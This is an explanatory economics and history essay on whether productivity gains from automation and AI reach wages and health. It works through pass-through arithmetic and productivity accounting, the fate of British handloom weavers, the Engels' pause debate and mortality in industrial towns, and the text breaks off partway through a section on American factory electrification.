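# Do productivity gains from automation and AI in industry reach living standards and health?

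## How a productivity gain can reach households, and how each step is measured

A productivity gain is an increase in what a factory, farm or laboratory can make from a given amount of labour, machines and materials. Spinning machines, electric motors, nitrogen fertiliser and industrial robots all brought such gains, and artificial intelligence has begun to. Over roughly the same period, people came to live much longer. *The Determinants of Mortality* (Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney, 2006) gives life expectancy at birth in England as 37 years in 1700 and about 77 when it was written. Economists and demographers have long disputed how much cheaper goods contributed to this increase, partly because several things have to happen before cheaper goods can lengthen lives.

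The gain from a cheaper process can reach a household through lower prices, higher wages, the profits of firms it partly owns, or taxes that fund things it uses. Effects on health come a step later, and some can be harmful because the same process can put people out of work.

### Who gets the $150

Suppose a plant makes a batch of 100 units and sells them at $10 each, which just covers its costs. Labour accounts for $6 of the $10, and materials and machines for the other $4. The plant employs 20 people, who each earn $30 for the batch. A new process then cuts the labour needed for each unit by a quarter, so the plant needs only 15 people. Labour now costs $4.50 a unit and the whole unit costs $8.50, which saves the plant $150 on the batch.

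| What the plant does | New price | Buyers | 15 remaining workers | Owners | 5 displaced workers | Labour's share of sales (60% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the price | $8.50 | +$150 | 0 | 0 | −$150 | 53% |
| Raises pay to $40 each | $10 | 0 | +$150 | 0 | −$150 | 60% |
| Keeps the saving as profit | $10 | 0 | 0 | +$150 | −$150 | 45% |

The five displaced workers together lose $150 in every row. On the day of the change, society is no richer overall, because that $150 has gone to other people. Society gains when the displaced workers produce something elsewhere. If three of them find work at their old pay, society is $90 better off, after subtracting the $60 the other two still lose.

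Real plants mix the three outcomes. *Pass-through* is the share of a cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price, so a price of $9.25 would mean a pass-through of 50%. Competition is the main thing that raises it, because a rival with the same process can undercut a plant that still charges $10. A textbook monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve passes on exactly half of the saving.

A price cut can also save some of the jobs. Buyers may want more at $8.50, and if they want 133 units, the plant needs all 20 people again. That would be a large response to a 15% price cut, though it does happen with goods that were previously too expensive for most people. The economist Alex Bick notes in the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* that more productive workers typically earn more and work fewer hours. A firm that keeps raising productivity while demand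 for its product hardly grows may still cut staff.

Governments tax the gain, whoever receives it. A 25% tax on profits would collect $37.50 if the owners kept the whole saving, but the government would lose income tax on the five lost wages and may have to pay benefits.

The value of a pay rise depends on prices, so economists use the *real wage*, which is pay adjusted for prices. The "consumption" real wage uses the prices of what workers buy, while the "product" real wage uses the prices of what the economy makes, including machinery that households don't buy. The two can diverge for decades if machines get cheaper while rents rise. Suppose the plant's product makes up a tenth of a family's spending. A 15% price cut then lowers the family's cost of living by 1.5%, and the consumption real wage of everyone who buys the product rises by about that much, whether or not they work at the plant.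 The attraction of falling prices as a route is that they reach many people, though each person gains only a little.

The losses fall on few people and are large for each. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys workers who lost a job because a plant closed or moved, because there was too little work, or because the employer abolished the position. BLS's *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts 3.3 million people who lost a job they had held for at least three years for one of these reasons between 2023 and 2025. In January 2026, 66.1% of them had work again, 18.3% were unemployed and the rest had left the labour force. Among those who had gone from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned as much as before or more, down from about 62% two years earlier. The survey does not separate automation from other causes, such as a lost customer or a bad year, and most of these losses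 probably had nothing to do with new machines, but the figures give an idea of what the five could face.

### The price-accounting identity

Official statisticians do for whole industries what the table does for one plant. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) and BLS jointly keep an account of each industry's output, inputs and prices, which BEA (2026) has extended to cover 1997 to 2024. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, two economists at BEA, use it to split the growth of an industry's price into parts. In simplified form:

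Δln P = wₖ Δln pₖ + wₗ Δln pₗ + wₘ Δln pₘ − Δln TFP

In words, output price growth equals input price growth, weighted by each input's share of costs, minus growth in *total factor productivity* (TFP). P is the output price, and k, l and m stand for capital, labour and materials (including energy and bought-in services). Each small p is an input price, and each w is a cost share averaged over the two years being compared. TFP growth is the part of output growth that growth in capital, labour and materials does not explain. A producer that can charge less while paying the same prices for inputs must have found a better way to make its product.

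The plant's input prices have not changed, so the first three terms of the formula are zero. Labour input fell by a quarter, a log change of −0.288, and labour's share of costs averaged 56.5% (the mean of 60% and 53%). TFP growth is therefore 0.288 × 0.565 = 0.163. The price fell from $10 to $8.50, a log change of −0.163, which matches the formula.

If the remaining workers receive the saving instead, their wage rises by a third, the labour term becomes positive and exactly cancels TFP growth, and the price stays at $10. If the owners keep the saving, the accounts record it as a higher price of capital, because the cost shares have to add up to one. The identity therefore holds whoever receives the gain, so a researcher can use it to see where a gain went but not why. Because TFP is calculated as a residual, it includes any error in the measured prices. Highfill and Samuels, for instance,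 want quality-adjusted price indexes for AI spending, but these do not yet exist.

TFP also differs from *labour productivity*, which is output per hour worked or per worker. At the plant, output per worker rose from 5 units to 6.7, a gain of a third, while TFP rose by about 18%. If the new process also needed a machine that cost $1.40 a unit, each unit would cost $9.90 instead of $8.50. Output per worker would still be up by a third and five people would still be out of work, but there would be only $10 to share out, and TFP would have grown by about 1%. The two measures can also move in opposite directions, as Fortune (2026) reported of the United States in May 2026.

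### Why output per worker can rise while demand for workers falls

The $9.90 plant is a small example of what Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call a "so-so" technology, one good enough to replace people but not to save much money. Their framework treats production as a set of tasks. A shirt needs designing, spinning, weaving, dyeing, bookkeeping and selling, and either people or machines can do each task. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which is the *displacement effect*. It also makes the product cheaper to produce, so output grows and firms need more people for the remaining tasks, which is the *productivity effect*.

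The sum of the two depends on an equation:

Wage bill = value added × labour share

The *wage bill* is everything employers pay for labour, and the *labour share* is the part of income that goes to workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo divide pay by value added, which leaves out bought-in materials, while Highfill and Samuels divide it by an industry's whole output and get a smaller figure, about 32% on average. Suppose automation cuts the labour share of value added from 60% to 55%. If value added grows by 20%, the wage bill still rises by 10%. If value added grows by only 5%, the wage bill falls by almost 4%, even though each remaining worker produces more. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that mediocre automation threatens workers more than brilliant automation does. They add that the outcome also depends on wages, because replacing scarce, expensive labour saves more and so has a stronger productivity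 effect.

Automation has not shrunk the labour share towards zero since the first spinning machines. In this framework, the reason is *new tasks*, meaning kinds of work that did not exist before and that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo give the example of American farming, where the labour share fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870 as reapers and harvesters spread. Work moved to industry, where pay already took a larger part of income, and where the labour share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890 as factories created new jobs.

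They also estimate these effects for the whole US private economy. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced labour demand by about 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.7% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. Productivity growth also slowed, and growth in the wage bill per head fell from 2.5% a year to 1.33%.

Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these numbers rather than counting tasks. They took the change in each industry's labour share, removed what changes in wages and the cost of capital could explain, and called the remainder displacement if it was negative and new tasks if it was positive. This works if markets are competitive. If firms gained the power to raise prices further above cost, the labour share would fall without any automation, and the method would wrongly attribute the fall to automation. The results do line up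 with separate measures of automation and new work across industries, which gives the method some support.

### From income to health

Cutler and colleagues describe the main ways that more income or cheaper goods can improve health. The most direct is food. Calories per person in Europe have risen by more than a third since the middle of the eighteenth century, and better-fed people are more resistant to most bacterial diseases. But English aristocrats of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries presumably ate well and lived no longer than anyone else. Food alone may not be enough, partly because of infection. Children with repeated diarrhoea may digest less than 80% of what they eat.

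Better housing helps in a similar way. So do public works such as filtered water and drained swamps, which households cannot buy for themselves and which depend on taxes and a government willing to spend them. Medicines help only when people get them. Diarrhoea, then among the world's leading causes of death, can be treated with a mixture of salts and sugar that costs very little, so price was not the only obstacle to treatment.

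Automation can make work safer or more dangerous. A machine may take over lifting that injures workers' backs, or it may speed up the line and bring their hands closer to blades. Exposure to smoke can also fall or rise, since a richer family can stop cooking over an open fire while the factory that raised its income pollutes the street. Industrial growth also drew people into crowded, unsanitary towns, where disease spread more easily.

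Productivity gains can also affect households through job loss. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the employment records of Pennsylvanian workers from the 1970s and 1980s to death records running to 2006. Among men with long service, death rates in the year after displacement were 50% to 100% higher than otherwise expected. Twenty years later they were still 10% to 15% higher. If this increase lasted indefinitely, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life. Men who lost more pay tended to show larger increases in mortality, which suggests that lost earnings explain part of the effect.

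Other studies find smaller or less certain effects. Zellers, Azzi and Latvala (2025) followed Finnish private-sector employees from the recession of the 1990s until 2020 and found a 9% higher risk of death among those who had lost their jobs. That figure is an average for both sexes over up to 30 years, so it is not directly comparable with the Pennsylvania estimate for the first year after a layoff. Yu, Kezios and colleagues (2025), in *Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022*, estimated about 19 extra deaths per 10,000 person-years among Americans laid off once, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 36. The Pennsylvania, Finnish and US studies all link job loss to higher mortality, but the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

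The usual summary measure of health is *life expectancy at birth*, the average number of years newborns would live if the death rates of a given year held throughout their lives. It is very sensitive to deaths in childhood. In England it rose by 30 years between 1841 and 1950, while life expectancy at age ten rose by half as much.

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted life expectancy against average income across countries. This relation at a single date, the *Preston curve*, is steep among poor countries and flat among rich ones. The curve has moved up over time, meaning people live longer at the same income, so income alone does not explain the gains in health. In 2000, for example, life expectancy in China was about 72 years, which Americans had reached only in 1970, although the average Chinese income was no higher than the American one had been in the 1880s. Preston estimated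 that income growth explained only about 15% of the rise in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s, and he attributed most of the rise to public health and medical knowledge. Khanna, O'Brien and colleagues found in *The U.S. Mortality Crisis as a Preston Curve Reversal* (2026) that the upward shift stopped in the United States after 2010.

The curve can be read the same way within a country. *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades* plots it across twentieths of the Swedish income distribution. From the 1960s to the 2010s, the curve shifted most at the highest incomes, particularly for men, which the study attributes to outside factors such as medical technology and healthier habits.

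Cutler and colleagues dispute some economists' view that the curve linking income to life expectancy proves growth is enough to improve health. They point out that between 1960 and 2000, life expectancy rose almost no more in countries that grew faster, whether over 10, 20 or 40 years. One reply is that when fewer children die, the population grows and income per head falls for a while, which could hide a real benefit of growth. Lutz and Kebede's *Education and Health* (2018) proposes schooling, rather than income, as a possible explanation for longer lives. It cites a regression by Preston in which a rise of 10 percentage points in literacy is associated with about two more years of life expectancy.

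### Separating cause from coincidence

Firms do not adopt machines at random. A plant that is already losing customers may automate to survive, and its job cuts then appear to be caused by automation. Researchers commonly try to correct for this in two ways.

*Difference-in-differences* compares how an affected group changed with how an unaffected group changed over the same period. Highfill and Samuels compared the quarter of US industries that use AI most with the rest, before and after 2022. Annual price growth rose from 1.2% to 2.3% in the AI-intensive industries, an increase of 1.1 points, and from 2.2% to 5.6% in the others, an increase of 3.4 points. The estimate is the difference between these increases, 2.3 points a year.

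Comparing AI-intensive industries with others measures the effect of AI only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, and there is good reason to doubt that here. Inflation was high in 2022 and 2023. Materials made up about 5% of the value of output in the AI-intensive industries and about 25% in the others, so a jump in materials prices would have opened a gap even without AI. Highfill and Samuels say they have not shown causation.

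An *instrumental variable* is an outside source of variation in who adopts a technology, which researchers use to separate the technology's effect from other causes. For example, one state might give a tax break for a certain machine while its neighbour does not, for reasons unrelated to how local plants are doing. If the share of plants adopting the machine is then 20 percentage points higher in the first state and employment is 2% lower, the implied effect is 2% divided by 0.20, or a 10% fall in employment at the plants that adopted the machine because of the tax break. This estimate is valid only if the tax break changes adoption and affects jobs in no other way. Researchers can test the first condition with data, but they mostly have to defend the second by argument.

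People used this idea before it had a name. In 1854 the physician John Snow compared cholera deaths among households supplied by two water companies, one of which sold water contaminated with human waste. A household's supplier determined how dirty its water was but had no other obvious effect on who caught cholera. The comparison would have been much less informative if one company had served only the poorer streets.

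## Cotton, steam and the British working class, 1770 to 1900

The two main steps in making cotton cloth are spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into fabric. British manufacturers mechanised spinning from the 1770s and weaving about forty years later. The two changes had nearly opposite effects on the people who did the work by hand.

Early in the eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's mule, a machine that drew out and twisted many threads at once, cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780. A mule with 100 spindles needed 1,000 hours around 1790, and power-assisted mules needed about 300 by around 1795. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) collect these figures in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, which also reports that cotton grew from about 1% of British GDP in the early 1780s to 7–8% in 1811–13, while its share of exports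 rose from 6% to 42% over roughly the same years.

The spinning machines took work from people who spun at home, and some of them rioted in 1779. But automating spinning also raised the demand for weavers, because the cheap yarn still had to be woven by hand. Many former spinners took up weaving, which they could learn quickly, do at home and start with very little money. By 1788 Britain had 108,000 handloom weavers. Their weekly pay rose from 75 old pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, according to *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020).

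### The handloom weavers

The gains did not last. Weavers earned 240 pence a week in 1806, 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Their real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. A parliamentary committee of 1835 worked out how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly pay would buy. The average was 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds in 1818–25. Weavers were petitioning for help at the time, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but unsympathetic witnesses described the same poverty. Weavers also seem to have worked much longer for the money, up to 14 or 16 hours a day in the 1830s.

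Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse in weavers' pay to the power loom, a weaving machine used in factories. The dates only partly support this. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, and the early ones were hardly faster than handlooms. By the mid-1820s one power loom could do the work of about seven and a half handlooms. Even at that later speed, the looms of 1813 could have replaced only 18,000 of the 212,000 weavers. Yet by 1815 average pay across the cotton industry had dropped from 200 pence to 150. Weavers bore most of that drop, because factory pay hardly changed.

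Part of the early fall probably came from crowding, as the number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 in a trade that almost anyone could enter. The power loom explains the later fall much better. Britain had 14,150 power looms in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833, and by 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers remained.

Weavers had few other jobs to move to. The power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, and their owners preferred women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily. Spinning needed few workers by then, and Lancashire had no other booming trade. Some weavers also refused factory work even when it paid better. The historian E. P. Thompson described weaving at home as a family occupation, in which people talked and sang at work and chose when to eat. Going into the mill meant giving that up for long hours under an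 overseer.

Those who did go into the factories gained little. Factory workers earned 121 pence a week in 1806 and 124 in 1820, but the 1820 wage bought about 10% less. For weavers and factory workers together, real pay fell by about half in those 14 years, while output boomed.

Some of the gain went to factory owners, although no complete series of their profits survives. Much of the rest went to buyers, because competition between mills made cloth cheaper. But clothing was only a small part of a working family's spending, and Britain exported a great deal of its cloth. The price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44% between 1801 and 1840, according to figures Crafts reports, so foreign customers received a good part of the gain from Lancashire's machines.

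### Ricardo on machinery

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, at first thought machinery was good for workers. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that it "did not lessen the demand for labor". Two years later he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy*, in which he said he had changed his mind.

The chapter bases its argument on the example of a manufacturer who has £13,000 a year to support his workers. One year he has half of them build a machine instead of producing food and other necessities. He ends the year as rich as before and takes his usual £2,000 profit, but much of his wealth is now in the machine. He has only £5,500 left to support workers the next year, so some lose their jobs.

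Nobody has found exactly when Ricardo changed his mind. The writer John Barton had sent him a similar argument in 1817, and Ricardo had rejected it. Acemoglu and Johnson think that events persuaded him. He entered Parliament in 1819, sat on the committee that dealt with poor relief, and heard repeated complaints from weavers. In August of that year troops broke up a reform meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester, many of them angry about weavers' pay. This explanation is plausible but rests on timing. Other historians, including Joel Mokyr, think Ricardo still expected machinery to raise the demand for labour in the long run.

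Acemoglu and Johnson distinguish between average and marginal productivity. Suppose ten people tend machines that do the work of a hundred. Average output per worker is ten times as high, but an eleventh person may add almost nothing, and employers base hiring and wages on what one more worker would add. Automation can therefore raise output per worker while lowering wages.

Acemoglu and Johnson think workers share in the gain when a cheaper product leads its makers, or related industries, to hire more people. Machine spinning met this condition because weaving expanded, but machine weaving did not because spinning already ran on machines. New tasks also help, but in their view these became common only after about 1850, with railways, heavy industry, and more design, repair and clerical work.

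They add that workers need enough power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832 fewer than 10% of British men could vote. Workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, while factory owners could informally agree not to hire anyone who had left a neighbouring mill. This part of the argument is the hardest to test because voting rights widened, unions grew stronger and new kinds of work spread during the same period, the second half of the nineteenth century.

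Crafts finds signs of new tasks rather earlier. Lower-middle-class families rose from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. That growth did little for a Lancashire weaver in 1820, but it matters for judging what happened to workers as a whole.

### Engels' pause and its critics

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Allen (2009) gave the name *Engels' pause* to the decades when British output per worker grew but real wages hardly did. In the estimates Allen started from, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. The profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20% during the pause.

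Allen explains both periods with one model. New techniques raised the demand for machinery, buildings and railways faster than savings could pay for them. Workers could not easily replace the missing capital, so the return on capital rose and its owners received a larger share of national income. They invested some of the extra profit, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to grow along with output. When Allen ran the model without the period's rapid population growth, the pause disappeared, because there were fewer new workers to equip.

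Crafts recalculated the numbers and found that Allen's method gives a 39% rise in output per worker, not 46%. The 12% rise in wages came from Charles Feinstein's cost-of-living index, and Allen's own revised index gives 18%. Crafts then used annual national income estimates that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015, which Allen did not have. The table gives Crafts's results, with the labour shares he reports from Allen and from the economic historian Gregory Clark.

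| Year | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Real consumption earnings | Real product wages | Labour share, Crafts | Labour share, Allen | Labour share, Clark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.0% | 56.5% | 58.4% |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 57.7% |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 59.0% | 48.3% | 60.9% |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 59.2% | 49.0% | 64.5% |
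| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 | 60.2% | 44.4% | 65.1% |

Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by 15.9% and real consumption earnings by 11.6%, both small gains for fifty years. Earnings fell well behind output after 1820 but had nearly caught up by 1850. On these figures, workers' living standards lagged behind output, but labour's share of national income did not fall in the nineteenth century.

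Most of the gap between Allen's and Crafts's estimates of the labour share in 1840 comes from the choice of price index. Crafts starts with a labour share of 55.8% in 1800 and adjusts it for the growth of wages relative to output per worker. Between 1800 and 1840, output per worker grew by a factor of 1.264 and product wages by a factor of 1.342, which gives a labour share of 59.2% in 1840 (55.8 × 1.342 / 1.264). Consumption earnings, which are the same money wages adjusted for consumer prices, grew by a factor of only 1.163. Using them instead gives 51.3%, close to Allen's 49.0%.

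Crafts is more convincing on this point. The labour share compares wages with the value of output, so both must be measured in the same prices. Britain made a lot of cotton cloth, which was quickly getting cheaper, while its workers spent most of their money on other things. The price index for output therefore diverged from the index for what workers bought, and a fall in workers' purchasing power relative to output could look like a fall in their share of income.

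Allen anticipated this objection and calculated the labour share in current prices, which needs no price index, using older estimates of national income by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole. The share still fell, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. The remaining disagreement is over how fast national income grew, and it matters more for later dates. Allen's growth rates imply that output per worker rose by about 69% between 1800 and 1860, against 44% in Crafts's table.

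Most of the other evidence favours Crafts. Allen himself later estimated labour's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846, using "social tables", contemporary lists of how many families belonged to each class and what they earned. Profits rose from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but in Crafts's figures most of that gain came at the expense of landowners, as rents fell from 21.8% to 8.5%.

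Clark's estimates are more optimistic still, with real earnings rising by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, faster than output per worker. Allen, in *Pessimism Preserved*, compared Clark's price index with Feinstein's, combined the best parts of both and got a result much closer to Feinstein's. He also objects that Clark measured rents from new lettings, which rose above average rents during the inflation of the Napoleonic Wars. This made national income in 1801 look too high and its later growth too slow. Allen finds a pause even with Clark's wages, though a milder one.

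Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, estimate a higher figure for the growth in real earnings, 35% between 1780 and 1840. Most historians multiply a day's pay by an assumed 250 working days. Humphries and Weisdorf instead used 6,800 payments to English workers hired by the year between 1260 and 1850, and added the value of their board and lodging. By comparing yearly pay with day rates, they also estimated that people worked well over 300 days a year during the industrial revolution. Part of the extra income was therefore payment for extra work, so not all of it meant a better life. Only 14% of the payments come from the north, where most of the cotton mills were.

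In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, Feinstein (1998) adjusted earnings for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns. He found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

Slow wage growth may still have been a good result for the time, as Crafts suggests in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021). Britain's population grew by about 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770, and by 1.13% a year over the next fifty years. Crafts calculates that in earlier centuries the extra people would have lowered real wages by about 25%.

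### The late arrival of steam

There was also little growth to share. Total factor productivity grew by only 0.3% to 0.4% a year before 1830 and by about 0.6% a year over the next thirty years. In 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making still employed only 13.4% of workers, and most of the others worked in trades that the famous inventions had barely affected.

Steam is the usual example of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads across most industries and keeps improving. James Watt patented his engine in 1769. In 1830 British steam engines still supplied only about 165,000 horsepower, partly because low-pressure engines burned so much coal. Crafts estimates how much steam added to the growth of labour productivity:

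| Period | Contribution of steam (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

Steam had its largest effect almost a century after the patent, once high-pressure engines had spread to factories, railways and ships. Real wages were already rising by then, so it is hard to blame steam for the earlier pause in their growth.

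### The weavers in the argument over AI

Some writers on AI now use this history as a warning, and others dispute their reading of it. In August 2025 the commentator James Pethokoukis wrote in the Washington Post that early mechanisation had mainly enriched factory owners, and he worried that a similar delay in workers' gains today would lead politicians to slow AI down. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected in December. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* cites the flat labour share and slow productivity growth before 1830, and concludes that there was too little new output for anyone to capture.

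The argument is effective against the claim that capitalists took everything, but not against the claim that workers waited a long time to benefit. Earnings that rise 11.6% in fifty years are close to stagnant, whatever the reason. The post also leaves out the handloom weavers.

*What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's May 2026 summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research, uses the weavers as its main case. It concludes that nothing guarantees workers a share of the gains from AI. One bad case is enough to support that conclusion, but the summary oversimplifies the cause by linking the whole collapse in weavers' pay to the spread of power looms between 1800 and 1820.

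Crafts disputes that the industrial revolution is a precedent for AI. People who fear AI imagine fast productivity growth that cuts labour's share of income, but Britain before 1830 had neither the fast growth nor the falling share. He agrees that mechanisation was devastating for some workers. This is consistent with his argument because the weavers were a small part of the country's workforce.

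### Life and death in the industrial towns

For most of the nineteenth century, people in large towns died younger than people elsewhere in the country. The table uses figures from *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870* (Davenport, 2021). The earliest figures for London and the country as a whole are averages for the 1840s.

| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 1838–44 | 1861–70 | 1891–1900 |
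|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool | 28.3 | 28.7 | 37.5 |
| Manchester | 29.8 | 32.3 | 38.3 |
| Leeds | 35.1 | 34.6 | 41.7 |
| Birmingham | 35.5 | 37.5 | 41.9 |
| Bristol | 35.8 | 39.4 | 48.1 |
| London | 36.7 | 37.7 | 43.7 |
| England and Wales | 40.4 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The national average includes the towns, so the gap between town and countryside was wider than the table suggests. Around 1840, about 35 people in every 1,000 died each year in the built-up parts of the Manchester district, compared with 21 in its rural parts. Small children fared worst. *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport, 2020) reports that, of children who reached their first birthday, 27% in Manchester and 30% in Liverpool died before their fifth, compared with about 9% in the districts around Crediton in rural Devon.

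Historians disagree about whether industry made the towns deadlier. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argued that life expectancy in the large towns dropped to 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. Szreter blamed councils in fast-growing industrial towns, where the ratepayers who elected them would not pay for drains, vaccination or decent housing.

Davenport objects that Szreter and Mooney's evidence for a fall in life expectancy between the 1820s and 1830s came from Glasgow alone, and that their estimate for Manchester covered only the most built-up part of the district. Using the whole district, she gets a life expectancy of 28 years for 1838–44 instead of about 25, and little change up to the 1860s. Deaths among children aged one to four did rise in the 1830s, but they also rose in rural parishes and in Stockholm, where the economy and population were barely growing. She thinks a more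 dangerous strain of scarlet fever is a likely cause. Scarlet fever accounted for 13% to 15% of deaths at those ages in England and Wales between 1851 and 1880, and for 3.6% in the 1880s.

Towns had been unhealthier before the factories came. London's Quakers, who were fairly prosperous, had a life expectancy of about 21 years in the first half of the eighteenth century. Smallpox inoculation and then vaccination, and probably more breastfeeding, helped reduce urban deaths before 1820. Industrialisation put many more people into towns, which were already unhealthy.

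National life expectancy had been rising since about 1750, but Davenport, Satchell and Shaw-Taylor (2019), in *Cholera as a 'sanitary test' of British cities, 1831–1866*, date a halt from 1820 to 1870. The share of people living in towns doubled between 1800 and 1860. At eighteenth-century urban death rates, this shift would have lowered the national average substantially. The flat average therefore implies some improvement within towns, as the demographer Robert Woods pointed out, although moving from a village to Manchester was still dangerous.

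Adult height is another measure of health, because children who are ill or underfed grow less. Records from institutions suggest that heights fell in the mid-nineteenth century, but historians disagree about how reliable the records are. Army recruits, for instance, were not typical men. If better civilian jobs drew taller men away from the army, the average height of recruits would fall even if the population's did not.

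Coal smoke probably did lasting harm. In 2018 Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon estimated that industrial coal use explained roughly a third of the extra mortality in towns in the 1850s. Roy Bailey, Timothy Hatton and Kris Inwood found that, among men born in the 1890s who enlisted in the First World War, those who grew up in the smokiest districts were almost an inch shorter than those from the cleanest.

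Higher pay alone did not lengthen lives quickly. Real consumption earnings rose by about 22% between 1840 and 1860 on Crafts's figures, while national life expectancy rose by less than a year between the 1840s and the 1860s. Real wages then grew by about 1.6% a year from 1860 to 1900, on Allen's estimates, and life expectancy began to rise steadily in the 1870s. By the 1890s it had risen by six years in Manchester and almost nine in Liverpool.

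Several other things changed at about the same time. Cities improved their water between about 1850 and 1900, and deaths from cholera, typhoid and dysentery fell sharply. Many working-class men gained the vote in the late 1860s, and Szreter credits them with making councils spend. Scarlet fever also became less deadly, for reasons that had little to do with wages or drains. We can't tell from the dates how much each change contributed. Studies of water filtration in American cities provide a cleaner test because the timing varied from city to city.

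Babies gained much less than older children. In Manchester the share of one-year-olds who died before their fifth birthday fell from 24% in the 1860s to 18% in the 1890s, but deaths in the first year of life rose slightly, from 200 to 211 per 1,000 births. Infant diarrhoea, one of the main causes of these deaths, did not decline until after 1900. Davenport suggests that dry toilets and flies kept spreading it after the water had improved.

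## Electricity and clean water in the United States, 1880 to 1960

Electric motors spread through American factories much faster than steam engines had spread through British ones, but they too took decades to raise productivity. Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machines in 1883. Manufacturing productivity did not start growing faster until after the First World War. Most farm families got electric light even later.

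In the same period, American cities began to filter and chlorinate their drinking water. Economists have credited both electricity and clean water with saving many infants, but they disagree about how many.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Other belts ran between floors through holes in the ceilings, which could also let fire spread. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if the engine broke down the whole factory could stop.

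*An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine, 1982) draws on engineering journals of the time to trace how electricity replaced this system. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left the shafts, belts and rows of machines where they were. The change saved money in small workshops, because a small steam engine burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and a very large one as little as 1.5, while a small motor was almost as efficient as a big one. Electricity also let mills use power from distant rivers. At Taftville, Connecticut, a motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms with power from a dam upriver.

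In the 1890s some factory owners began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Engineers called this group drive. General Electric proposed it in 1893 for a cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, with 17 motors on the ceiling, and won the contract with the most expensive bid. A factory with group drive could shut one department while the others kept working. It could also put departments in separate wings, which would have been very awkward with one long shaft.

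Unit drive went further by giving every machine its own motor. With the shafts gone, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so material moved straight from one to the next. Cranes could travel overhead where belts used to hang. Buildings could be lighter because roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, and a growing firm could add a wing without stopping production. The air was also cleaner without the moving belts, which had kept oily dust circulating.

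The saving in power mattered much less than these changes. Fuel or purchased electricity usually made up 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost. In tests at the US Government Printing Office, presses with their own motors used 12% less power per impression than presses on a shared drive when all 13 were running, and about 40% less when only five were running. But the office's chief electrician thought the power saving was trivial compared with a 15% rise in output, which he valued at $45,000. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

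### Why the gains waited until the 1920s

The table combines Devine's figures for the power that drove factory machinery with productivity estimates by the economist John Kendrick. The electric motor figures include motors that ran on electricity the factory generated itself.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power | Steam engines' share of power | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
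|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
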